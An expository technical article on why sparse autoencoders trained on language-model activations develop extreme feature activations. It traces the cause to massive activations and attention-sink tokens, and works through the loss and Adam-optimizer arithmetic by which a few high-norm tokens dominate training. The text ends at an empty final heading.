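# Extreme feature activations in sparse autoencoder training: causes and remedies

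## What a sparse autoencoder computes and when an activation is extreme

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of another network as a sum of a few parts chosen from a large set. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models, hoping that each part represents something a person can recognise, such as a place, a language or a bug in a piece of code. In some training runs, the numbers inside the SAE become extremely large, a few parts are used for every input, or the training loss jumps.

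### Input activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that every layer then revises. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector at one token and one layer is the input activation, x. Researchers often take it from the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that passes from layer to layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's release of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its Gemma 3 models, also includes SAEs trained on the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers that feed this sum.

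Single entries of x are hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps somewhat with the others. If that is right, each activation is a mixture of a few directions from a very long list, and an SAE can estimate that list. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They had features for deception, the Golden Gate Bridge and security flaws in code. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

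### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder gives every feature i a score, by comparing the input with that feature's encoder direction w_i and adding a bias b_i. A function called ReLU then replaces negative scores with zero:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The result f_i(x) is the feature activation. The decoder multiplies each feature activation by that feature's decoder direction d_i and adds everything up, together with one bias vector that is the same for all inputs:

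x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + f_M(x) d_M

Many versions subtract b_dec from x before encoding. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x by lowering the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², where the bars stand for Euclidean length. One error of length 100 therefore adds as much to the total as 10,000 errors of length 1.

Squared error alone does not make the features sparse, so a sparse autoencoder needs another way to limit how many are active. Four methods are in common use. The oldest adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of all feature activations, where λ sets how much weight sparsity gets. The penalty pushes weak activations to zero, but because it grows with the size of each activation, it also shrinks the activations that should be large.

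*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error, often with an auxiliary term to revive features that have stopped firing. TopK keeps the same number of features for every token, however much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens get one feature and others more than 80. After training, a single threshold replaces this selection, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, defines BatchTopK the same way.

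JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. A score above the threshold passes unchanged, and any other score becomes zero. The loss adds a penalty of λ for every active feature, regardless of the size of its activation. A tiny shift in the threshold usually doesn't change the loss, so ordinary training has no gradient with which to adjust it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) therefore estimate the gradient in *Jumping Ahead* from scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

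Of the four methods, only the L1 penalty directly penalizes large activations. The other three allow a feature to fire at any strength as long as the reconstruction is accurate.

### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of input activations (4,096 in Gemma Scope 2). The SAE encodes and decodes the batch, and the program computes the loss and its gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. The program averages the gradients over the batch and passes the average to an optimizer, the rule that determines how much each weight changes.

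Nearly everyone who trains SAEs uses Adam, the optimizer of Kingma and Ba. For each weight separately, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of recent squared gradients, and moves the weight against the gradient by

learning rate × (average gradient) / (√(average squared gradient) + a tiny constant)

The researcher picks a small learning rate, such as the 0.00007 that McDougall and colleagues used. Because of the division, the steps would keep their size if every gradient became a hundred times larger and stayed that way. Two settings control how many past steps the averages reflect. With the common choice of 0.9 and 0.999, the average gradient reflects roughly the last ten steps and the average squared gradient roughly the last thousand. After the update, many recipes rescale every decoder direction to length 1 before the next batch.

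### Why the raw activation means little

Suppose one feature fires at 2 with a decoder direction of length 1, and another fires at 200 with a decoder direction of length 0.01. Each adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction. The quantity that matters is therefore the contribution:

contribution of feature i = f_i(x) × ‖d_i‖

In a ReLU autoencoder, multiplying w_i and b_i by 100 and dividing d_i by 100 makes f_i 100 times larger on every input but leaves x̂ exactly the same. The same is true of JumpReLU if the threshold is also multiplied by 100. In TopK and BatchTopK, this rescaling can change the output because the raw scores also determine which features are kept. Training can exploit this freedom to rescale features unless something fixes the decoder lengths.

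Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) multiplies each term of the L1 penalty by ‖d_i‖, so that the penalty applies to the feature's contribution, f_i‖d_i‖. Without this factor, as Templeton and colleagues note, an SAE could avoid the penalty by using small activations and long decoder directions. After training, Anthropic's researchers rescale the weights so that every decoder direction has length 1 and the outputs don't change, which makes f_i equal to the contribution. Templeton and colleagues call the product f_i‖d_i‖ the "feature activation", which causes some confusion. It is safer to call f_i the feature activation and the product the contribution.

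A contribution still has to be compared with the size of the inputs, which research groups scale differently. Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average norm, or length, of an input is the square root of its number of coordinates, or 64 for a model with 4,096 coordinates. In Gemma Scope 2, the average squared norm is 1. A contribution of 2 is therefore about 3% of a typical token's norm in Anthropic's 4,096-coordinate case, but about twice a typical token's norm in Gemma Scope 2. Gao and colleagues scale each token separately to length 1, which removes differences in length before the SAE receives them. The median norm at the layer is the most useful basis for comparison, because a few huge tokens can inflate an average.

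### Four things that go by the name "extreme"

Complaints about exploding activations can refer to any of four situations:

| What is extreme | Where it occurs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| High-norm token | In the data, at a few tokens | Norm of x against the median norm at that layer |
| Constant offset | In the data, at every token | Norm of the mean activation against the variation around it |
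| Large feature activation | In a trained SAE | Contribution against the median norm |
| Diverging or spiking run | In the training process | Loss from step to step |

High-norm tokens mostly come from massive activations, which are extreme values that a language model produces in a few coordinates of a few tokens. These tokens tend to have much larger norms than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, filtered the inputs of a released set of SAEs for Qwen models at 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested, so hardly any tokens at those layers can have had norms between 5 and 20 times the median.

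A filter of that kind would miss a constant offset. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes a coordinate that sits near 1,000 on every input while the others vary around zero by about 1. Every token's activation vector then has a similarly large norm, so none stands out, but the offset still makes many features fire on every input or on none.

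Large feature activations can result from either condition in the data, or from neither. For example, the feature that fires at 200 with a decoder direction of length 0.01 doesn't need an unusual input. A high-norm token also doesn't have to activate many features. Bussmann and colleagues found that the special token at the start of a text, which often has a high norm, activated very few.

A training run diverges when its loss rises and does not come back down, and spikes when its loss jumps and then recovers. Extreme data can contribute, but the learning rate also matters independently of the data. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate that still converges shrinks with the square root of the number of features, so making the dictionary four times as large halves that rate on the same data. In a comparison of five sparsity methods on eight models, Delisle and Tan mark one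 run as diverged. That run trained a Gated SAE, a variant with separate weights for whether a feature fires and how strongly, on Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations dominate the variance more than in any other model they tested. They still report results from other random seeds in the same configuration, so the tokens alone cannot have determined the outcome.

### What extreme activations cost

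Some features in the dictionary can be dead, meaning that they fire on no input. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues got almost no dead features on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure with a large constant offset. If 70% of a dictionary of 32,000 features is dead, the rest can represent at most 9,600 concepts. Dead features don't prove that the inputs are extreme, because their share can also rise with dictionary size. On the same layer of the same model, Templeton and colleagues had about 2% dead features with 1 million features, 35% with 4 million and 65% with 34 million.

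High-norm tokens also waste active features. In the models that Delisle and Tan studied, massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance at middle layers along a single direction. When a standard TopK SAE with 64 active features processed a token with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of those features aligned at least slightly with that direction, though one well-aligned feature could have represented it.

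Extreme activations also distort the lists used to interpret features. Researchers often name a feature after the inputs on which it fires most strongly. Leaving the bias aside, a token whose vector is 100 times longer than another's and points the same way gets 100 times the score. A few tokens with long vectors can therefore fill the top of the list for every feature that points partly in their direction, whatever those features respond to elsewhere. Top examples are an imperfect guide even without this problem. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on a forum, argues that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature mostly fires on text unrelated to the bridge. Rankings by importance, meaning how much the language model's predictions worsen when one feature is set to zero, are also affected. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from different random starting points and looked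 for matching features. In the five worst-affected models, between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 most important features, on average, had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

Reconstruction of ordinary tokens also gets worse, and the standard score, variance explained, may not show this. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction from the inputs and retrained, the error outside it fell in every model, by 0.8% to 33.9%. Ordinary tokens accounted for about 84% of the improvement in GPT-2. Some of the gain came from the extra number that carries the removed direction, but with the total budget held equal, 68% to 80% of the gain remained in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, and nearly all of it in Qwen-2.5-7B.

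A run that diverges may leave no usable dictionary, which wastes a lot of compute when the SAE is large. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens.

A large activation is not always an error. Apart from its bias, the reconstruction can never be longer than the sum of the features' contributions. Suppose the median token in a layer has norm 60 and one token has norm 6,000. If an SAE reconstructs that token with 64 features and a small bias, at least one feature must contribute about 94 or more, which exceeds the norm of the median token. Any SAE that reconstructs the token accurately with that many features will therefore have an activation that looks extreme. The language model may also depend on the large component. Delisle and Tan add the removed direction back before they return the reconstruction to the model, because the model uses it for attention sinks, which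 are tokens that receive much attention regardless of their meaning.

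## Tokens with very large activations inside language models

In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel reported values of up to 3,000 in a few coordinates near the end of GPT-2. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in many larger models and named it. By their definition, a massive activation is a coordinate whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 or more times the median at that layer. In short texts, Llama-2-7B had at most four of them among roughly 40,000 values. Sizes and positions differ from model to model:

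| Model | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | The first token, and the first period or newline |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | The first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | The first token, delimiters, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

Two very large activations are enough to give a token a high norm. In Llama-2-7B, a token with the two largest values, 2,622 and 1,547, has a norm of about 3,040. An ordinary token has a norm of about 19 if its 4,096 coordinates have a typical size of 0.3.

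Some models have no massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applied the same definition to a wider range of models. It found none in OLMo-2-7B but reported values above 65,536 in Gemma 3, which is beyond the range of float16, a common 16-bit number format.

### How a feed-forward block creates the spike

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where these values come from. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (the MLP sublayer), which processes each token separately. Both read a normalized copy of the residual stream and add their output to it. In Llama-2-7B, the very large values appear in a single step, at the feed-forward block of layer 2. Before that block, the affected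 tokens have ordinary magnitudes. In Qwen3-8B the step happens at layer 7, and in Qwen-2.5-7B the increase is split between two blocks, at layers 4 and 5.

The feed-forward block in these models computes

FFN(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

where h is the normalized input, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. For the tokens that spike, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. The block then multiplies one linear function of h by another, so each output coordinate is quadratic in h. In the few coordinates that spike, one direction s accounts for nearly all of the result:

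output in coordinate k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

The gain λ_k is unusually large in these coordinates. Normalization gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so (s · h)² equals d times the squared cosine between h and s. With 4,096 coordinates, (s · h)² is about 3,300 when the cosine is 0.9 and about 10 when it is 0.05. Few tokens spike because h is rarely close to s in direction.

All the spiking coordinates have nearly the same s, so they spike together in fixed proportions. The four largest values from Llama-2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio is about 1.7 within both the first pair and the second, which is consistent with fixed proportions if each pair belongs to one token.

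The normalization before the feed-forward block also contributes to the spike. After dividing a token's vector by its length, most models multiply each coordinate by a learned scale. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) found that at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates with large scales, so it leaves the normalization larger than the other tokens' vectors. In that analysis, the feed-forward block is the main source of the spike, and the normalization regulates its size.

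Very large activations also appear in models without this type of feed-forward block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard model and 3,369 in one with the older GeLU feed-forward block. The maximum was 688 in a model with a single linear layer in place of the feed-forward block and 637 in one with only attention blocks, but these values built up over many layers. Activations also grow gradually in some released models, such as Phi-2 and OPT.

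### Why the first token spikes

At each position, an attention head outputs a weighted average of the value vectors from that position and all earlier ones. The first token has no earlier positions, so it receives only its own value vector. For that token, the attention block therefore reduces to a linear map that is the same for every text, and this map turns the token's vector towards s. Which token comes first hardly matters. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of Llama-2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items in first position, 31,887 spiked. Most exceptions in the models they tested were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

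Averaging also shortens vectors that point in different directions. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model the value vectors as unit vectors that all have the same cosine α with a common axis. If p_i is the share of attention that goes to position i, the expected squared length of the output is

α² + (1 − α²) × (p_1² + p_2² + …)

For the first token, the sum in brackets and the expected squared length are both 1. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions, the sum is 0.1, and with α = 0.5 its output has a length of roughly 0.57. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured average length also falls, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. Later feed-forward blocks can amplify this difference.

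Delimiters reach the same state in a different way. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, periods and newlines attend mostly to themselves in early attention heads, so they behave almost as if nothing came before them. This doesn't obviously explain why only the first period or newline spikes in Llama-2-7B.

Llama and Mistral models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. To test whether the effect depends on that token, Peng and colleagues removed it and counted how many attention heads still gave the first position more than 30% of their attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of such heads fell only from 93.7% to 89.4%, and there was no real difference from the third layer on. The model rebuilds the attention sink within two layers from position alone. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%.

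Peng and colleagues attribute the contrast to sliding-window attention, in which later tokens can no longer attend to the first one, so training does less to make the model mark that position. They leave a detailed test to later work. Their count also covers only the first position, so it would miss a sink that had moved to a delimiter. A first-token spike does not always require a BOS token, since Qwen3-4B has none and its first token still spikes on every kind of input that Shi and colleagues tried.

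### From the spike to the last layers

A large value stays in the residual stream until some block subtracts it. Between the early and late layers, the other blocks' additions to the spiking coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike, so its magnitude stays almost constant across most of the network.

Each block nevertheless reads a normalized copy. Before the learned scale, RMSNorm, the normalization in Llama and Qwen, computes

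RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

When each token's vector is rescaled to norm √d, no coordinate can exceed √d, which is 64 in Llama-2-7B. For the token with norm 3,040, the value 2,622 becomes about 55 and 1,547 becomes about 33. A coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004, whereas on an ordinary token with norm 19 it would become about 0.7. The rescaled vector has two large entries and keeps almost nothing specific to the word.

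Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign, which bring the token's activations back to the normal range. This happens at the feed-forward block of layer 31 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, and only at the last block in Llama-3-8B.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

A vector that hardly changes from text to text can serve as a constant. Every later token can attend to the first one, and if the first token's value vector is always the same, attending to it adds the same vector each time. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as biases. Setting the massive activations of Llama-2-13B to zero at one layer raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on WikiText from 4.88 to 5,729, while replacing them with their average values left it at 4.88.

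The damage from zeroing varies a lot between models. In a similar test by Owen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B went from 5.13 to about 8,977, but Phi-4 went only from 6.08 to 6.23 and Falcon-2-11B from 4.91 to 5.28. They found no clear indicator of which models would be badly affected.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also argue that massive activations cause attention sinks, but later findings conflict with this claim. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, held the three coordinates with the largest values at fixed, ordinary levels throughout the network. In Llama-3-8B, the share of attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. In GPT-2 it barely changed, from 0.547 to 0.550, and in Pythia-410m it rose from 0.640 to 0.713. Predictions got much worse in GPT-2 and Pythia too, so the intervention did affect those models. Li links the difference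 to the type of normalization, but the models also differ in size and position encoding, and the test used only eight sequences.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an intermediate result from a narrower intervention. In Llama-3.2-1B, changing one input coordinate of the feed-forward block that creates the spike is enough to remove the massive activations. The first token's share of attention in the next layer then falls from 0.89 to about 0.46, which is still a lot for one token.

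Sun, Canziani and colleagues approached the question through training. They changed one part of their 7-billion-parameter model at a time and counted the heads in which some position in the first half of the text receives more than 30% of the attention on average:

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
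| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate (DynamicTanh) instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A learned gate on each attention channel, controlled by the current input | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

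The normalization changes almost eliminate massive activations but leave the sinks. In the last row, activations are ten times larger and there are far fewer sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks usually occur together because of the standard architecture, and that neither requires the other. The gate removes both, which fits their view that a sink lets a head switch off when it has nothing useful to add.

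Other work also suggests that attention sinks can exist without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the gradients through the value vectors during training suppressed massive activations, but the sinks persisted. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) reports that removing the sink token's value vector brought sinks back in a model without massive activations.

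These findings conflict less than they seem to. Li's result for Llama-3-8B concerns a finished model, whose attention heads have learned to rely on the large coordinates. The training experiments show that a different model can learn attention sinks without large coordinates. Li's result matters more to a researcher training an SAE on Llama, because the SAE works on a finished model.

The result on output normalization may not hold for every released model. Owen and colleagues trace the huge values in Gemma 3 to an output normalization that itself produces excessively large numbers. It can do this because it divides a vector by its length and then multiplies it by a learned scale, which the formula does not limit.

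### What an SAE receives

The share of high-norm tokens in an SAE's training data depends on sequence length. One such token per sequence makes up 0.8% of the data if sequences are 128 tokens long, which is about the share that Delisle and Tan's filter removed. If sequences are 4,096 tokens long, it makes up only 0.02%.

These few tokens carry very little information. Across 100 sequences, the largest value in Llama-2-13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine similarity between different spike tokens approaches 1 after the early block that creates the spike. A large dataset therefore contains many near-copies of one very long vector, and their effect on training depends on the loss.

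The layer the SAE reads matters just as much. In Llama-2-7B, massive activations fill the residual stream from layer 2 to layer 30, so they would be present in the inputs to an SAE at layer 15 but not to one on the output of layer 1. In feed-forward outputs, they should appear mainly at the blocks that create or cancel the spike, since the blocks between have much smaller outputs. Normalization gives every token's activation vector the same length before the learned scale is applied. The scale can make the lengths unequal again, as in Qwen3-4B, but the differences are far smaller than the original gap of a hundredfold or more. The spike token's vector still points in its unusual direction.

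### Positions that a simple rule misses

Dropping the first token of every sequence works for Llama-2-13B and GPT-2, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only on that token. In Llama-2-7B, this leaves massive activations on the first period or newline. In Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-2-70B, it also leaves them on other delimiters and words with little meaning and, in Llama-2-70B, on a "2" in some dates.

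Filtering by token identity can also fail in other ways. In Qwen3-4B, the affected token is whichever comes first, so dropping only BOS tokens does nothing. In Mixtral-8x7B, adding a BOS token moves some of the massive activations onto it. Instruction tuning removes massive activations from newlines in that model, so a list of tokens that fits the base model can be wrong for its chat version.

A token's isolation in the early attention layers explains more of these cases than its position does. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a token in the middle of a text became an attention sink once researchers blocked it from attending to anything earlier. Many data pipelines pack several documents into one sequence and block attention between them. This isolates the first token of each document in the same way, so it may well have very large activations, even at position 700.

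Repetition can have a similar effect. If a text opens with the same token twenty times, such as a row of dashes, all twenty tokens end up with the same activation in Llama and Mistral. This is because position in these models affects how much attention each token gets but not the value vectors, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector. If the first token has a high norm, dropping it therefore leaves nineteen other high-norm tokens.

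## How a few large tokens dominate the loss and the weight updates

High-norm tokens make up a tiny fraction of an SAE's training data and are nearly alike, but a single one can affect a training step more than thousands of ordinary tokens combined. This is because the squared error and the gradients that update the SAE's weights both grow with the square of a token's norm.

### The gradients for one feature

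Let r = x − x̂ be the part of an input that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that the loss on that token is ‖r‖². The reconstruction contains the term f_i d_i, so any small change in the decoder direction d_i moves x̂ by f_i times that change. The chain rule then gives

gradient for d_i = −2 f_i r

The encoder direction w_i affects the loss only through the feature activation. If feature i is active, a small change in w_i alters f_i by the dot product of that change with x, and each unit of f_i moves the reconstruction by d_i:

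gradient for w_i = −2 (r · d_i) x

If the feature is inactive, both gradients are zero.

If the token becomes c times longer without changing direction, every score in a ReLU or TopK SAE with zero biases becomes c times larger, and so do f_i, x̂ and r. The gradient for each active feature's direction multiplies two quantities proportional to c, so it grows by a factor of c². A token 50 times as long therefore produces gradients 2,500 times as large for these directions. The gradient for the encoder bias, −2 (r · d_i), contains only one such quantity, so it becomes 50 times as large.

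A token's loss grows with the square of its norm only if its relative error stays the same. If the SAE has learned a token of norm 50 so well that its error is no larger than an ordinary token's, the two tokens add equally to the loss. But the large token's f_i and x are still about 50 times as large, and so are its gradients.

In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) found that, for the median feature, the quarter of tokens with the largest norms produced encoder gradients 1.6 to 2.0 times as large as the quarter with the smallest norms. A quarter of all tokens is a broad group, so this ratio is weak evidence about the rare tokens with 50 times the typical norm.

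### The loss in one batch

A batch of 4,096 tokens drawn from sequences of 1,024 tokens contains 4 first tokens on average. If the reconstruction starts at zero, each token's loss is its squared norm. If first tokens have norm 50 and all others have norm 1, the first tokens contribute 4 × 2,500 = 10,000 to the loss and the other 4,092 tokens contribute 4,092. About 0.1% of the tokens therefore produce 71% of the loss.

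The share depends on how long the sequences are and how large the first tokens are:

| Sequence length | First tokens per batch | Share of loss at 10 times the typical norm | At 50 times | At 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 9% | 71% | 91% |
| 256 | 16 | 28% | 91% | 98% |
| 128 | 32 | 44% | 95% | 99% |

The middle row matches the batch size and sequence length of the example in *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, Decode Research's guide to a software library for SAEs. That example uses a one-layer model, in which the first tokens' activations are not necessarily large.

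Measurements from bigger models fit the last row. Delisle and Tan, who cut their texts at 128 tokens, found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% when they left out the first position. Nearly all of the variance must therefore have come from first tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction still accounted for 99.7% without the first position, so leaving it out is not enough for that model.

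High-norm tokens can affect a feature that fires on both them and ordinary tokens more than their share of the loss suggests. Their activations point in almost the same direction, so their gradients add up, while gradients from ordinary tokens partly cancel. For example, the sum of 4,092 vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions has a length of about 64. Dividing the whole dataset by one constant, as McDougall and colleagues do, doesn't change any of these proportions.

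Sparsity penalties also limit feature use less on long tokens than on ordinary ones. When a token is 50 times as long, its squared error is 2,500 times as large, but an L1 penalty is only 50 times as large, and JumpReLU's penalty of λ per active feature doesn't change. If a feature must remove 1% of an ordinary token's squared error to offset its λ, it needs to remove only 0.0004% of the long token's. By this arithmetic, an SAE with either penalty can use more features on long tokens before the penalty outweighs the reduction in error.

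### What the SAE learns from these tokens

A single feature can remove most of this loss. Its encoder and decoder both point in the direction that the long tokens share, and a negative bias keeps it at zero on ordinary tokens. In the example, it fires at about 50 on each first token. An SAE that learned only this feature would explain about 71% of the variance.

Trained SAEs seldom learn such a simple solution. Delisle and Tan measured each feature's alignment as the squared cosine between its decoder direction and the dominant direction. Only five of their ten dictionaries had a feature that scored 0.6 or more, and none had more than two. All ten had between 38 and 106 partly aligned features, which they call tiles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tiles fire almost exclusively on the first token.

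A case with two features shows how tiles work. Put their decoder directions at an angle θ on either side of the dominant direction. If both fire equally, their sideways parts cancel, and together they reconstruct a token of length a when each has the activation

f = a / (2 cos θ)

For a token of length 50, each feature fires at 50 if θ is 60 degrees. If cos²θ is only 0.01, the lower limit for tiles in some of the models, each has to fire at 250. A feature activation can therefore be several times the length of the token that causes it, and TopK does not prevent this.

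The cancellation also explains why these features look so important when a researcher sets one to zero. Removing one of the two features that fire at 250 leaves an error of length 250 on a token of length 50. To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each of the 50 most important features, one at a time. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole feature. They also measured the cancellation directly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the squared lengths of the sideways parts added up to about 457 times the squared length of their sum. For random sets of features, the ratio was about 1.

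Using two features takes a total activation of a / cos θ instead of a, so penalizing activations should discourage it. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another training run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. However, the penalty did not reduce similar features to a single one, and the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300.

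Initialization had more effect on the number of tiles. When Delisle and Tan started some GPT-2 runs with one feature already pointing along the dominant direction, the median fell from 65 to 1. Reconstruction was slightly worse in these runs, as the unexplained share of the variance outside that direction rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. Doubling the dictionary size without this initialization left the median at 64.

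### One rare large gradient in Adam

Adam's division by the root of the average squared gradient limits the effect of large gradients, but it works less well when a large gradient is rare. If g is the current gradient, Adam's two running averages are

m = β1 × (previous m) + (1 − β1) × g

v = β2 × (previous v) + (1 − β2) × g²

and the weight moves by the learning rate times m / √v. (Adam also applies a correction that matters mainly early in training.)

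Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time. Then m and v are both 1, and each step equals the learning rate. Now a gradient of 100 arrives. With β2 = 0.999,

v = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 11

and √v is about 3.3. With β1 = 0, m is simply the new gradient, so the step is 100 / 3.3, or about 30 times the usual size. With β1 = 0.9, m is only about 11 and the step is about 3 times the usual size.

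A jump of this size is plausible. A feature that fires on 1% of ordinary tokens receives gradients from about 41 of them in a batch. If each gradient has length 1, their sum has a length between roughly 6 and 41, depending on how much they cancel. A single token of norm 50 can contribute a gradient of length up to 2,500, which is about 60 to 390 times the length of that sum.

SAE recipes differ in these settings. McDougall and colleagues use β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999, while Delisle and Tan use the more common 0.9 and 0.999. The GPT-2 SAEs in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) use 0 and 0.9999. The same gradient of 100 has a different effect in each:

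| Recipe | β1 | β2 | Step on the large gradient | Ordinary steps just afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | 0 | 0.999 | 30 times the usual | 3.3 times smaller |
| Delisle and Tan | 0.9 | 0.999 | 3 times the usual | 3.3 times smaller, once m has settled |
| *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* | 0 | 0.9999 | 71 times the usual | 1.4 times smaller |

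In the middle row, β1 = 0.9 keeps the large gradient in the average, so it continues to push the weight in the same direction over the next few dozen steps. The extra movement again adds up to about 30 ordinary steps, which makes this setting less safe than it looks, although later gradients have time to counteract the movement.

The harm a step does also depends on the learning rate. At McDougall and colleagues' rate of 0.00007, an ordinary step can turn a decoder direction with 4,096 entries by about a quarter of a degree. If every entry took a step 30 times as large, the direction would turn by about 8 degrees, which is a large change but hardly enough to ruin a dictionary. The GPT-2 recipe has a learning rate of 0.0004 and 768 entries per direction, so a step 71 times the usual size could turn a direction by 38 degrees. But that recipe rescales every input to the same norm, so the large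 gradient could not come from a token with a large norm.

The slowdown afterwards lasts much longer than the jump. With β2 = 0.999, the excess in v shrinks by 0.1% per step, so after 1,000 steps, ordinary steps are still only about 45% of their usual size. In total, the weight loses about 1,500 ordinary steps' worth of movement, nearly 8% of the 20,000-step runs that Delisle and Tan use.

This arithmetic about Adam shows how a rare large token could cause a loss spike in an SAE, but it is not evidence that any particular spike began this way.

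### Large tokens in every batch

The first tokens in the 71% example are not rare in this sense. If shuffled batches contain 4 on average, about 98% contain at least one, so Adam's averages already reflect their gradients. If long tokens give a weight a gradient of 100 at every step, v settles near 10,000 and the steps return to their usual size. A gradient of 1 from ordinary tokens then changes the step by only 1%. The loss can therefore fall smoothly while training fits the weights almost entirely to the long tokens.

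This phase ends once the SAE reconstructs the long tokens well. In Delisle and Tan's trained SAEs, error along the dominant direction made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Even then, the long tokens' remaining gradients can keep v high, because each gradient still includes a large factor, either f_i or x. Ordinary tokens would then still produce smaller steps than they would without the long tokens.

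One first token per sequence is too regular to cause a rare large gradient, but less regular events can. A text that opens with the same token twenty times can put twenty high-norm tokens into one batch, and poor shuffling can bunch first tokens together. A high-norm token can also activate a feature that has long been silent, and then even a small gradient can cause a large update. After 10,000 steps without a gradient, Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, is close to zero, and with β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.999 almost any new gradient produces a step about 32 times the learning rate.

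### Measured effects in SAEs

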